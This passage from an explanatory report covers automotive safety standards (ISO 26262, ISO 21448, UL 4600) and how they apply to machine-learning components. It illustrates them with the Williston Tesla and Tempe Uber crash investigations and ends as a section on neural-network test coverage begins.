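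### Rating a runaway throttle

In *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System*, published by NHTSA, Becker, Nasser and Attioui (2020) worked through the early phase of ISO 26262 for an electric car, considering dangers such as unintended full throttle in traffic. An electric car has no throttle plate, so "throttle" here means the flow of power to the motor. The researchers listed 19 functions of the accelerator system and considered what would happen if each one malfunctioned, for example by delivering more than intended or acting without a request. This and another method of analysis gave them seven vehicle-level hazards, including uncontrolled propulsion.

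They then considered each hazard in concrete driving situations and rated each case for severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that people may well not survive). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and reflects the share of its operating time that a car spends in the situation. More than 10 percent counts as E4, and about 1 percent as E2. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means that the harm would be difficult or impossible for the people involved to avoid.

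| Hazard and situation | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled propulsion at 100 to 130 km/h in heavy traffic, rear-wheel drive | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| The same, front-wheel drive | S3 | E4 | C2 | C |
| Loss of power above 130 km/h in heavy traffic, poor visibility, slippery road | S3 | E2 | C3 | B |

ISO 26262 has a table that gives the ASIL for every combination of the three ratings. When all three are at least 1, the ASIL depends only on their sum. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower is QM, for "quality management", which means that the company's normal quality procedures are enough. A hazard takes the highest ASIL that it reaches in any situation, so uncontrolled propulsion gets a D. A feature that only operates at standstill, such as one that stops the car from rolling back on a hill, can get a B for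 the same hazard, because an impact would happen at low speed.

Exposure refers to how common the driving situation is, not the fault. No part of the ASIL rating depends on how likely the throttle is to fail, so Toyota's argument that no realistic fault could have caused the Oklahoma crash would not have lowered the rating.

The ratings depend heavily on judgement. Becker and colleagues report that their analysts disagreed about two of the seven hazards, and that no public statistics exist on how well drivers control such events. A one-step change in the controllability rating can move a hazard from D to C (see table).

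### From the safety goal to the parts

Each hazard leads to a safety goal, which is a requirement on the whole vehicle. Becker and colleagues wrote that engineers must mitigate uncontrolled propulsion to ASIL D when the acceleration exceeds a certain strength for longer than a certain time, but they did not specify either threshold.

A goal like this is too general for a circuit designer or a programmer to work from, so engineers next derive requirements for individual parts, which inherit the goal's ASIL. The study derived 112 requirements, 49 of them for the computer that turns the pedal position into a torque command. They are illustrative, and NHTSA has not adopted them as rules. One requires the computer to detect any single hardware fault that could violate a safety goal, and to bring the car into a safe state before the fault becomes dangerous. For some faults in torque control, industry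 practice allows 200 milliseconds. A car at 120 km/h travels about 7 metres in that time, and even at an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared it gains less than 4 km/h.

The safe state depends on which parts of the system still work. If one of two redundant elements fails, the car can still deliver full torque, but the torque builds up more slowly and an amber light comes on. If both fail, the car limits its speed and a red light comes on.

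Some of these requirements are directly relevant to the Camry. A second processor can check the first by regularly sending it inputs with a known correct answer and intervening if the answer is wrong or late. This check is much more demanding than a watchdog that a hardware timer keeps resetting. Becker and colleagues also want the car to store pedal, brake and torque data from before and after any fault that violates a safety goal. Investigators in Oklahoma had no such record. But the study rates this requirement only QM, because a recording does not prevent the crash.

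### Splitting a requirement between independent parts

Developing a part to ASIL D is expensive. In *Assisted Assignment of Automotive Safety Requirements*, Azevedo, Parker and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that the largest jump in cost comes between ASIL B and C. ISO 26262 lets developers avoid some of this cost through ASIL decomposition.

Suppose uncontrolled propulsion can happen only if the main computer commands too much torque while a separate chip fails to cut the motor's power. The two parts can then share the requirement. The standard assigns QM the value 0, A the value 1, B 2, C 3 and D 4, and the values of the two parts must add up to at least the value of the original requirement. ASIL D can therefore be split into B plus B, C plus A, or D plus QM. If either part could cause the hazard alone, that part needs the full D.

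Even a small system can have many ways to distribute the levels. Azevedo and colleagues modelled an electronic brake on a single wheel, with just two hazards, and their software found 125. It could then rank them using rough cost figures.

*ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) states that both decomposed requirements keep the original ASIL if engineers can't allocate them to sufficiently independent elements. For example, Becker and colleagues write that a failure in one element's power supply or communication path must not affect the other's. Toyota's two pedal sensors, which shared an input circuit, would have had trouble meeting this condition.

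The addition is a convention, not a probability calculation, because two ASIL B programs do not have known failure rates to multiply. Developers who put monitors around neural networks rely on the split into D plus QM, which lets a simple, independent part carry the whole safety requirement so that the complicated part carries none.

### Numbers for hardware, methods for software

For random hardware faults, ISO 26262 has numerical targets. At ASIL D, dangerous failures from all such faults together should occur less than 10⁻⁸ times per hour, or less than once in 100 million hours of operation. There is also a target for the single-point fault metric, which measures how much of the hardware's total failure rate the design protects against:

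single-point fault metric = 1 − (rate of faults that can violate the safety goal on their own) / (rate of all faults in the safety-related hardware)

The single-point fault metric has to reach 99 percent at ASIL D. For example, if the hardware has one fault per million hours, at most one in a hundred of those faults may go uncaught. That is 10⁻⁸ per hour, so a design that just meets the 99 percent target would use up the whole allowance for dangerous failures.

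Koopman estimated that a fleet of Camrys would have about 31 dangerous hardware failures a year, without subtracting the faults that the fail-safes would have caught. At the ASIL D limit, the same fleet would have one or two.

Software has no such target. A program does not wear out, and a bug has the same effect whenever the same circumstances recur, so a failure rate has no clear meaning unless one knows how often those circumstances occur. Azevedo and colleagues describe the techniques for estimating the probability of software failure as immature. ISO 26262 instead relies on the idea that sufficiently rigorous development leaves an acceptably small risk. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) counts 83 methods in Part 6, the software part of the first edition, including coding guidelines, reviews, tests derived from requirements, and measures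 of how much of the program the tests have run. The standard marks each method as highly recommended, recommended or neutral for each ASIL. Running redundant software in parallel, for instance, is neutral at ASIL A and B, recommended at C and highly recommended at D.

The coverage measures show how this rigour increases. For example, a rule might cut the motor's torque when three conditions are true: the accelerator is pressed, the brake is pressed, and the vehicle is travelling at 10 mph or more. Statement coverage requires the tests to run every line, so one test with all three conditions true is enough. Branch coverage also requires a test in which the rule does not act. At ASIL D, the standard highly recommends a stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage, which requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This rule would need four tests,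 one with all three conditions true and three in which only one condition is false, a different one each time.

A reviewer can then trace each test to a requirement, the requirement to the safety goal, and the goal to the hazard. This chain is the core of the safety case under ISO 26262. It shows that somebody looked for errors systematically, but not how many remain.

### A pedestrian detector in the same procedure

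The early steps also work for a car that should brake when a camera and a neural network detect a pedestrian. The hazard is that the car fails to brake. Driving among pedestrians is common and a collision could kill, so an analyst might choose E4 and S3. If nobody is supervising the car, controllability would be C3 and the result ASIL D. A supervising driver lowers the rating, sometimes a lot. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives a QM rating to a hands-off steering function that switches on when it shouldn't, because the driver remains responsible, although it considers severe injuries possible.

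The car has to brake for pedestrians in its path. This safety goal isn't a problem either, but turning it into a requirement for the detector is difficult.

Part 6 assumes that engineers can specify completely what each piece of software must do. Salay and Czarnecki tried to do this for pedestrians. An upright object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head in the right places is almost certainly a pedestrian, but a person in a wheelchair doesn't fit that description. Almost nothing taller than eight feet is a pedestrian, but most shorter things aren't pedestrians either. Even the description of a standing person is incomplete, because a program that checks it needs a definition of "leg" in terms of pixels.

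A specification covers every input, including those nobody anticipated, so the training images cannot replace one. Correct answers on those images are also weak evidence for verification, because training adjusted the weights to produce them.

Code coverage becomes almost meaningless, because the program that runs a network goes through nearly the same lines for every image. One photograph of an empty street could achieve close to full statement coverage, whether the weights are good or useless. (Researchers have since proposed coverage measures for the network itself.)

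Reviewers can't interpret the network's weights either. Salay and Czarnecki argue that reviewers might not need a specification if they could. People are experts at recognising pedestrians, so a reviewer who followed the detector's logic could notice errors in it.

Developers can measure a neural network's error rate, which they usually can't do for ordinary software, but ISO 26262 sets no limit on it. Suppose that a detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000, and that a car has to brake for a pedestrian once in 100 hours. The car would then fail to brake about once in a million hours, a hundred times more often than the ASIL D limit for hardware. That limit doesn't apply here because it covers random hardware faults, and nothing in this detector has broken. The standard's methods for software don't include a permissible failure rate. ISO (2018) also states in the scope of the second edition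 that the standard does not address the nominal performance of electronic systems, meaning how well they do their job when they are working as designed. A developer who cuts the misses to one in a million therefore gets no credit for it under the standard.

The estimate is also less reliable than a failure rate for a solder joint. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, point out that test data give only a statistical guarantee, and that dangerous situations may be underrepresented because they are rare. A car could also meet an unlucky set of inputs and perform worse than the true average.

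### How many of the methods still apply

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki of the University of Waterloo went through all ten parts of the first edition to find where machine learning makes a difference. They found problems in the hazard analysis in Part 3 and the software development in Part 6.

In Part 6 they counted 75 techniques, 34 for individual software units and 41 for the architecture that connects them. (The later count of 83 apparently adds eight coding guidelines.) They assumed that programmers would still write the architecture by hand and use networks only inside individual units, and they sorted the 34 unit techniques into three groups. Some apply directly, mostly because they treat the unit as a black box, such as testing inputs at the boundaries of the permitted range. Fault injection, in which engineers deliberately damage a component to see what happens, also works, since engineers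 can break a network's connections or change its weights at random. Other techniques need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which colleagues go through a program step by step. About 40 percent, or roughly 14 techniques, don't apply at all.

The standard highly recommends many of the techniques that apply directly, but mostly at the lower ASILs, so this helps less with a function that needs ASIL C or D.

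In their 2018 follow-up, Salay and Czarnecki separated the effect of lacking a specification from the effect of lacking a readable implementation. They weighted each method by how strongly the standard recommends it and averaged the results over the four ASILs.

| What the developer has | Verification methods that remain usable | Testing methods that remain usable |
|---|---|---|
| A readable implementation but no specification | 50% | 52% |
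| A specification but no readable implementation | 26% | 97% |

A neural pedestrian detector has neither, and the table does not include that case. But a method that works when both are missing must also work when only one is, so the usable share is at most 26 percent for verification and 52 percent for testing.

These numbers help locate the problem, but they don't measure how much safety is lost. Some of the methods that no longer apply hardly matter. A rule against using one variable name for several things prevents confusion among programmers, and a network has no variable names. Tests derived from requirements are only a few entries in the list, but without them the testing can't be traced back to the hazards. The numbers also count a method as applicable if it can be carried out, regardless of whether it finds any faults. Boundary value testing counts as fully applicable, for instance,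 but it is not obvious where the boundary values of a street scene are.

Later authors sometimes state the conclusion more strongly than the Waterloo analysis does. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) write in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* that functional safety standards have traditionally failed to address the characteristics of machine-learning software, and then cite the Waterloo work. This is fair for specifications and reviews, but according to the 2017 paper, a significant part of the standard still applies unchanged.

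### Proposals for changing the standard

The most basic proposal in the Waterloo papers is to avoid machine learning where possible. Salay and Czarnecki would add a decision gate at the start of software development, requiring engineers to program any function they can specify completely. An ordinary program using radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) could detect any obstacle within 10 metres, but it could not detect pedestrians specifically. For braking, the more general function might be enough, since a car that stops for all obstacles also stops for pedestrians. The idea is sensible, but the example leaves out the danger of braking hard for every plastic bag, and telling bags from children again requires recognition.

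Where machine learning is necessary, they would replace the complete specification with two documents. One sets out requirements for the data, so that reviewers can check whether the images cover the conditions in which the car will drive. The other is a partial specification, which lists whatever engineers can say for certain. It can include invariants, which are changes to the input that must not change the output. If F is the detector, I an image and g a function that shifts the contents of the image one pixel to the right, the requirement is

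F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I.

Like a normal requirement, this covers infinitely many cases, and engineers can test it or sometimes even prove it.

The usefulness of a partial specification depends on which errors it can catch. The height limit can filter out false alarms, but in the braking example missing a pedestrian is the more serious error. To catch that error, engineers must specify when the detector has to report a pedestrian, which runs into the problem of defining a leg. Invariants help a bit more, because they catch a detector that reports a person in one image but not in the shifted one, though a detector that misses the person in both still satisfies the requirement.

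Salay and colleagues did not expect better data to be enough at high ASILs, so they wanted the standard to require fault tolerance as well. For example, a vehicle could use several pedestrian detectors with different designs and training data, and a disagreement between them would indicate that one may be wrong. Another option is to restrict the learned component to choosing among actions that engineers already know to be safe.

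They also recommended that the standard not encourage end-to-end networks, which go straight from the camera image to a steering command. ISO 26262 is written for systems made of units with stable, separate functions. Any such structure inside an end-to-end network emerges during training and can change arbitrarily with the next training run, so the network has no stable units to which the standard's unit-level methods could apply.

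A further recommendation is that the standard define its methods by their purpose, such as making the implementation clearer, instead of prescribing details that only make sense in languages like C. Another is that it widen its definition of a hazard to include harm that occurs without a malfunction, as when a driver stops paying attention because the assistance system seems more capable than it is.

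The 2017 paper doesn't provide an acceptable error rate for any ASIL. Its proposals would give reviewers more to look at, but reviewers would still have to decide for themselves when a detector is good enough.

### The case for keeping most of it

Engineers who defend ISO 26262 can reply that a network is a small part of the system around it. The camera, processor, memory, power supply and brakes can all fail in the traditional ways, and the hardware targets apply to them regardless of what the software computes. Skoglund and colleagues, who studied a learned battery estimator, read the newer AI standard to mean that ISO 26262 still covers the vehicle function as a whole and everything in it that isn't AI, including a conventional program that prepares the sensor data, even if that program belongs to the AI system.

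Their case study shows that this makes a practical difference. They treated the estimator as if it were a sensor and started from the standard's list of sensor failures: readings that are out of range, offset, stuck or oscillating. A conventional monitor could handle some of these, so they needed the special AI procedures only for the rest.

The argument also extends to some of the software that runs the network. The weights are fixed once training ends, so the program in the car has a complete specification, which is to compute the exact function those weights define. If a compiler translates the network incorrectly for the car's processor, engineers can detect the error by comparing the outputs with the original network's, and ISO 26262 already has requirements for confidence in software tools such as compilers. The failure analysis also needs little change. Salay and colleagues concluded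 that a faulty network fails as most faulty software does, by producing a wrong output for some input.

This is a good argument for keeping the standard, but it does not address whether the network has learned the right function. A faultless processor can run a correctly compiled detector that does not recognise wheelchairs, and all the evidence ISO 26262 requires for the processor and the compiler would still be correct.

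### The next edition

The second edition came out in December 2018, a year after the Waterloo analysis. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2011) limited the first edition to passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg, but the second covers almost all production road vehicles except mopeds. It also added a part on semiconductors, according to Leadvent Group's *Understanding ISO 26262*, but it did not solve the problem with learned components.

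The third edition may go further. *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), an article by the testing and certification company UL, reports that preparations began in autumn 2023. In the more detailed Chinese version, UL expects the committee to keep the existing requirements while adapting Part 6 to machine learning, and to add guidance on handling training data. These expectations date from early in the process, and the final text could differ.

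The revision is also running later than the 2027 publication UL expected. ISO's *WD 26262-7.2*, which will replace Part 7, is still a working draft, and ISO lists the second working draft of the vocabulary part with a status date of 3 March 2026. In July, the consultancy Omnex (2026) gave a new timetable, with another draft at the end of 2026, a draft for the formal vote in the last quarter of 2027, and publication in the second quarter of 2028.

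## Crashes in which nothing was broken, and the standards written for them, 2016 to 2022

Around the time of the Waterloo analysis of ISO 26262, two fatal crashes in the United States showed the same gap. In both cases the car drove into something an attentive person would have seen, and investigators found no broken part. Two later standards, ISO 21448 and UL 4600, deal with hazards of this kind.

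### Williston: a trailer seen from the side

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph on a divided highway near Williston, Florida. Its driver assistance system, Autopilot, was controlling the steering and speed. An oncoming truck turned left across the road, and the Tesla went under the trailer without slowing down. The impact tore off the roof and killed the driver.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but doesn't assign legal fault, looked into the crash. According to its report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds. Autopilot was active for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and in that time the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

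NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), the closing report of a separate defect investigation, explains why the car did not brake. Automatic braking required the camera and the radar to agree that there was a vehicle ahead, a requirement that reduces the risk of braking hard for no reason. The camera's classifier relied on a large set of images of vehicles from behind, and the radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. The trailer was side-on and crossing the car's path, so it matched neither the images nor the direction of movement.

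None of the dozen manufacturers NHTSA asked had designed their automatic braking for crossing traffic. On a test track, neither a Tesla nor a comparable Mercedes responded effectively to a dummy vehicle crossing its path. NHTSA found no defect and no case in which the systems failed to perform as designed, although it added that closing the investigation did not prove that no defect existed. NTSB likewise wrote that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck".

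The NTSB named the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's inattention as the probable cause. It also considered Autopilot's design a contributing factor, because the system let the driver ignore the road for minutes at a time. According to the owner's manual, automatic steering was for roads with entry and exit ramps. This highway had ordinary junctions, yet the car's software classed it as a "preferred roadway" and would have allowed speeds of up to 90 mph.

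### Tempe: a pedestrian the software kept reclassifying

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with a human operator behind the wheel to supervise. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with an experimental ADS. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

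The ADS sorted everything it detected into vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles and "other". It predicted each object's path from the object's previous positions (its tracking history) and a goal that depended on its class. The goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, was usually to continue along that lane. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, so the software predicted that they would stay where they were. Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored its tracking history and started again.

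NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
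| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Stationary after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; steering around it is no longer possible, and the software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's lane; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
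| 0.02 | – | The operator turns the wheel |

When a person walks across a road at a steady pace, her past positions can be used to predict where she will be next. The software discarded those positions each time it reclassified her. A single position contains no information about speed, so the software then predicted that she would stand still. When it kept one classification long enough to build up a new history, it expected her to travel along the left lane like a car or a cyclist.

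The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and doing so might not have been enough for it to predict that she would cross. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that the design did not account for jaywalking. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and it could predict that they would cross only if it continuously classified them as pedestrians and measured their motion.

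### Why the car did not brake in the last second

Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. They defined an emergency as any situation that required a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared or a jerk (the rate of change of deceleration) above 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. If a collision was still avoidable afterwards, the car braked up to its limits. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because the designers had not allowed hard braking merely to soften an impact.

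A rough calculation from NTSB's figures suggests that the jerk limit mattered more than the one-second suppression of braking, which has had much of the attention. When the emergency began, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian and travelling at 43 mph. If it had started braking at once but increased its deceleration by only 5 metres per second squared each second, it would still have hit her at 30 mph or more. Uber later raised the limit to 20, which would have reduced the impact speed to slightly over 20 mph. The main problem was that the software recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, although the radar had detected her more than four seconds earlier.

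The remaining safeguards were also missing. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid the crash. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking switched off whenever the ADS was active, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not prioritise between their commands. Volvo's simulations suggest that the emergency braking might have prevented the crash or reduced its severity.

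Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its class changes, and removed the braking suppression. The NTSB reports that when Uber replayed the crash data through a September 2018 version, the software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is only modest evidence for each fix, because Uber ran the simulation itself on a crash it already knew about, and the new version also contained other changes.

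### Searching for a fault

An engineer who checked the Tempe car for everything that ISO 26262 covers might have found no fault. The radar and lidar worked, the ADS reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and NTSB found no mechanical defect. The tracking software ignored an object's old positions each time it reclassified the object, as its designers intended, and the system suppressed braking for one second, as planned. Each of these functions could have passed a test against its own requirement. The camera software in the Williston Tesla could have passed too, because it searched for the kinds of vehicles it was designed to detect.

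Software that forgets where a pedestrian has been could be seen as badly designed, and therefore as having a systematic fault. The introduction to ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) accepts that functional insufficiencies can be read this way, but points out that ISO 26262 assumes the intended functionality is safe and addresses deviations from it. An analysis of deviations will therefore miss a problem in the intended behaviour itself.

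The hazard was also easy to foresee. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they occasionally met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Their training covered such situations. The company's crash records, however, contained little warning of the hazard. Of 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, 33 involved another vehicle hitting the test car.

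The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. This ranking is reasonable for a test car with a supervisor on board, but without one, safety would depend entirely on the software and the risk assessment.

### Known and unknown, safe and hazardous

ISO published ISO 21448 as a Publicly Available Specification in January 2019 and then as a full standard in June 2022. The full standard extends the scope to all levels of driving automation and adds a clause on what manufacturers do once customers are driving the cars. It applies to functions that rely on complex sensors and algorithms to interpret the vehicle's surroundings. It isn't intended for airbags or stability control, for which engineers already have well-established methods. ISO has listed the standard as due for revision since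 October 2025.

In the standard's model, a triggering condition that exposes a functional insufficiency leads to harm only if somebody is in danger and nobody regains control in time. ISO gives the example of a highway assistance system with a camera that monitors the driver. One triggering condition makes the car steer wrongly, and a second prevents the camera from detecting that the driver isn't paying attention. A crash requires both conditions and an inattentive driver. The Williston crash fits this pattern well. The braking system failed to respond to the side of the trailer, and the check on the driver measured only force on the steering wheel, which couldn't show whether the driver was watching the road.

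Engineers sort scenarios by whether they know about them and whether the system handles them safely, which gives four areas:

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car ahead slows down, and tests show that the system brakes | A trailer crosses the road, and engineers know that the system won't brake |
| Unknown | Nobody has considered the scenario, but the system would cope | Nobody has considered the scenario, and the system would fail |

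The aim is to make the known and unknown hazardous areas small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers can move a known hazardous scenario into the safe area by changing the system or restricting where it operates. They have to discover an unknown scenario before they can do this, so a successful search initially makes the list of known hazards longer. A company that reports many new hazards may therefore be making progress.

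"Known" is ambiguous here. Uber's operators knew about jaywalkers, but the path prediction did not allow for them. A scenario helps the analysis only if the people who have encountered it pass it on to the people who design the software.

### The crossing trailer in the ISO 21448 process

The collision with the trailer in Williston is a convenient example for illustrating the steps of the standard because so much information about the system is public. The analysis below is a reconstruction, not Tesla's own.

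Engineers first specify the function. The system keeps the car in its lane, follows slower vehicles and brakes for them, and its ODD consists of roads with entry and exit ramps. Next they look for hazards, such as the car not braking for a vehicle across its lane. A crash like this can kill people, and the driver may not react in time to prevent it, so the hazard needs an acceptance criterion for the risk that remains.

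Abbaspour and colleagues list several principles for choosing a criterion for acceptable risk. For instance, a new system should be at least as good overall as what it replaces, or its risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. They also show that a function with a low ASIL still needs an assessment of the remaining risk under ISO 21448. They rate the hands-off steering function only QM, but it needs this assessment because drivers might not always prevent the harm.

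The engineers then search for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions. The camera classifier depends on rear views and the radar on vehicles travelling in the same direction, so a long trailer crossing the road is an obvious candidate for a triggering condition. According to NHTSA, a project it sponsored had already tested emergency braking systems against crossing vehicles and reported in 2011 that the systems usually recognised the target very late or not at all.

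To judge whether the response is acceptable, engineers can multiply three estimates:

crash rate = (crossing trucks met per hour) × (share for which the system does not brake) × (share for which the driver does not brake either)

Suppose a car on ordinary highways encounters a truck crossing dangerously ahead once every 10,000 hours, the system never brakes for it, and the driver fails to react in one of every 100 such cases. The car would then crash once per million hours, which is 100 times too often if the acceptance criterion is one crash per 100 million hours.

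The standard groups the possible remedies into changes to the system, restrictions on the function, handing control to the driver, and measures against misuse. Engineers could change the system by adding side views of trucks to the training images and revising the radar's logic. If the system then missed only one trailer in 20, the rate would fall to one crash per 20 million hours, which is still too high. Or they could restrict the function by blocking its activation on roads with ordinary junctions. If crossing trucks are a thousand times rarer on the remaining roads, this restriction alone meets the criterion. The NTSB recommended restrictions of this kind. Tesla's first changes after the crash mainly addressed misuse. The car warned inattentive drivers sooner and withdrew automatic steering after three warnings.

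The three factors are not independent. People monitor an automated system less carefully when it rarely fails, as the NTSB points out in its Tempe report. Better software could therefore reduce the second factor but increase the third. An engineer who treats the driver's reliability as a constant will be too optimistic.

After each change the engineers update the specification and repeat the analysis. They then verify the sensors, the planning software, the brakes and the complete system in known scenarios, for example with dummy trailers of different heights and colours in different light. Someone reviews all the results and recommends whether to release the function. After release, the manufacturer watches for incidents that contradict the analysis.

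### How many unknown hazards remain?

Even if engineers have dealt with the crossing trailer, the same classifier might miss an overturned truck or a vehicle carrying an unusual load, and they cannot test for cases that nobody has identified. This is the weakest point of the approach. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) describes road traffic as an open context, an environment that engineers cannot fully specify in advance because it is too complex and keeps changing. The clause of ISO 21448 on unknown scenarios is only about two pages long, though a 34-page annex gives further guidance on testing.

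The remaining risk is hard to reduce when it is spread across many very rare conditions. If there are 100,000 of them and each occurs once in a billion hours, a car will meet one about every 10,000 hours, yet finding and fixing any single condition makes almost no difference. If a few unknown conditions caused most of the risk, testing would soon find them.

System-theoretic process analysis, which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is one way to find such conditions. It starts from a model of everything that controls the vehicle, including the people. Analysts consider how each control action could be unsafe, for instance by coming too late, and then trace the possible causes, though only those they can imagine. For the car in Tempe, this could have led them from "the brake command comes too late" to the discarded tracking history and the second in which braking was suppressed, without any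 road testing.

Simulation can vary the light, speeds and positions of objects in far more combinations than a test track allows, but it includes a hazard such as the overturned truck only if someone has modeled it. Long road tests, which ISO 21448 includes, can encounter hazards that nobody modeled, but encountering very rare conditions takes an enormous number of miles (the arithmetic is given with the driving records below). Monitoring customers' cars supplies those miles but exposes the public to the hazards it finds.

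Statistics can at least help to estimate how much is missing. Suppose a test fleet records 2,000 hazardous situations, and engineers sort them by triggering condition. If 60 conditions turn up exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate, a method from the 1950s, puts the probability that the next hazardous situation has a new cause at

(conditions seen exactly once) / (all situations recorded) = 60 / 2,000 = 3 percent.

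If the fleet records one hazardous situation per 100 hours, it should meet a new triggering condition about every 3,300 hours. Engineers could use the trend in this interval to decide when to stop testing.

The calculation is simple, but its assumptions are hard to satisfy. It holds only for roads and software like those in the test, so moving to a snowy city or retraining the network makes it less reliable. Someone also has to notice that a situation was hazardous and decide whether a crossing trailer and a crossing bus count as one condition or two. The estimate also doesn't measure the severity of a new condition, which could result in anything from a slightly late stop to a death.

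Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, agree that developers can't test the whole driving environment and that many safety arguments are therefore statistical. None of these methods can prove that few unknown hazards remain, but using them together can make that claim more plausible, mainly because they tend to miss different hazards.

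### UL 4600 and its prompts

UL 4600 starts from the safety case. UL developed the standard with Edge Case Research, a company co-founded by Philip Koopman, the standard's principal author, who had earlier testified against Toyota. The first edition appeared in April 2020, with further editions in 2022 and 2023. The standard is meant for vehicles that drive without human supervision. While it was still a draft, the NTSB expected it to focus on production vehicles at Levels 4 and 5 and not to give comprehensive guidance for testing, so a test car with a human supervisor, like the one in Tempe, would have been outside its main focus.

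The standard contains long lists of prompts, or topics that a safety case has to consider. Some are mandatory, while developers can leave out others if they explain why. A prompt about people who cross the road in unexpected places would have required Uber's engineers either to show how the software handled jaywalkers or to write down that it didn't. The prompts make it harder to forget a hazard that somebody has already met, but they can't do much about one that is new to everyone.

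UL 4600 requires the developer to choose and justify the thresholds. It sets no required number of test miles or maximum error rate. An assessor independent of the development team checks whether the argument is complete and the evidence supports it.

Safety performance indicators are the standard's main way of dealing with unknown hazards. Each is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. For example, a developer might claim that the ADS classifies road users consistently enough to predict their paths, and count how many tracked objects change class more than twice. If the count exceeds the threshold, the claim is false and someone has to revise the system or the argument, even if there has been no crash. An indicator like this might have exposed the weakness in Uber's software on one of the earlier trips, though the developer still has to think of measuring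 the right thing.

### Objections to the safety case approach

The most obvious objection to UL 4600 is that two companies could both conform to it with very different levels of risk, because each sets its own thresholds. Koopman answers that nobody knows a fixed set of tests that would show an automated vehicle to be safe, so a pass mark would give false reassurance. This is a convincing reason not to invent one. But without a pass mark, much depends on the assessor's competence and independence, and a buyer can't infer how safe a car is from its conformity to the standard.

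Another worry is confirmation bias, since people who set out to argue that their product is safe tend to collect evidence that it is. Loba and colleagues report that arguments built around whatever evidence was already available have contributed to severe incidents, including in aviation. They cite a comparison in which ISO 26262 can be read as having developers finish the safety argument just before release, and UL 4600 as having them base the whole development on it. Starting the argument early helps because developers can still change the design if they find a gap. UL 4600's other protections are independent assessment and prompts that list common mistakes.

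Chen and colleagues, one of whom works at the self-driving company Wayve, use a method called Assurance 2.0 that requires developers to record "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be wrong. An engineer would write "unless the classification keeps changing" next to the claim that the software predicts pedestrians' paths. The team must then refute the defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. This is more demanding than a list of prompts because the doubts must be specific to the product, and it also takes more work. Chen and colleagues note that critics already consider traditional safety cases expensive and think they slow innovation, and that people still write and update most of them by hand.

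Practice seems to lag behind the standard. Loba's team, which includes engineers from the truck maker TRATON and the ride-sharing company MOIA, treats UL 4600 as one of several bases for a structured safety argument. The team wants developers to write that argument alongside the system from the first concept, but in its experience carmakers commonly leave it until the rest of the work is done.

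## Testing and proving properties of neural networks, 2017 to 2026

Code review and code coverage, which supply much of the evidence for conventional software, reveal little about a neural network. Since 2017 some researchers have looked for better ways to measure how thoroughly tests exercise a network. Others have tried to prove that a network behaves correctly on every input in a set, including untested ones.

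### Counting active neurons

A network consists of units called neurons, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum z through a simple function. The most common one is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves the others unchanged. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed treating neurons as coverage tools treat lines of code. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold t for at least one input x in the test set T:

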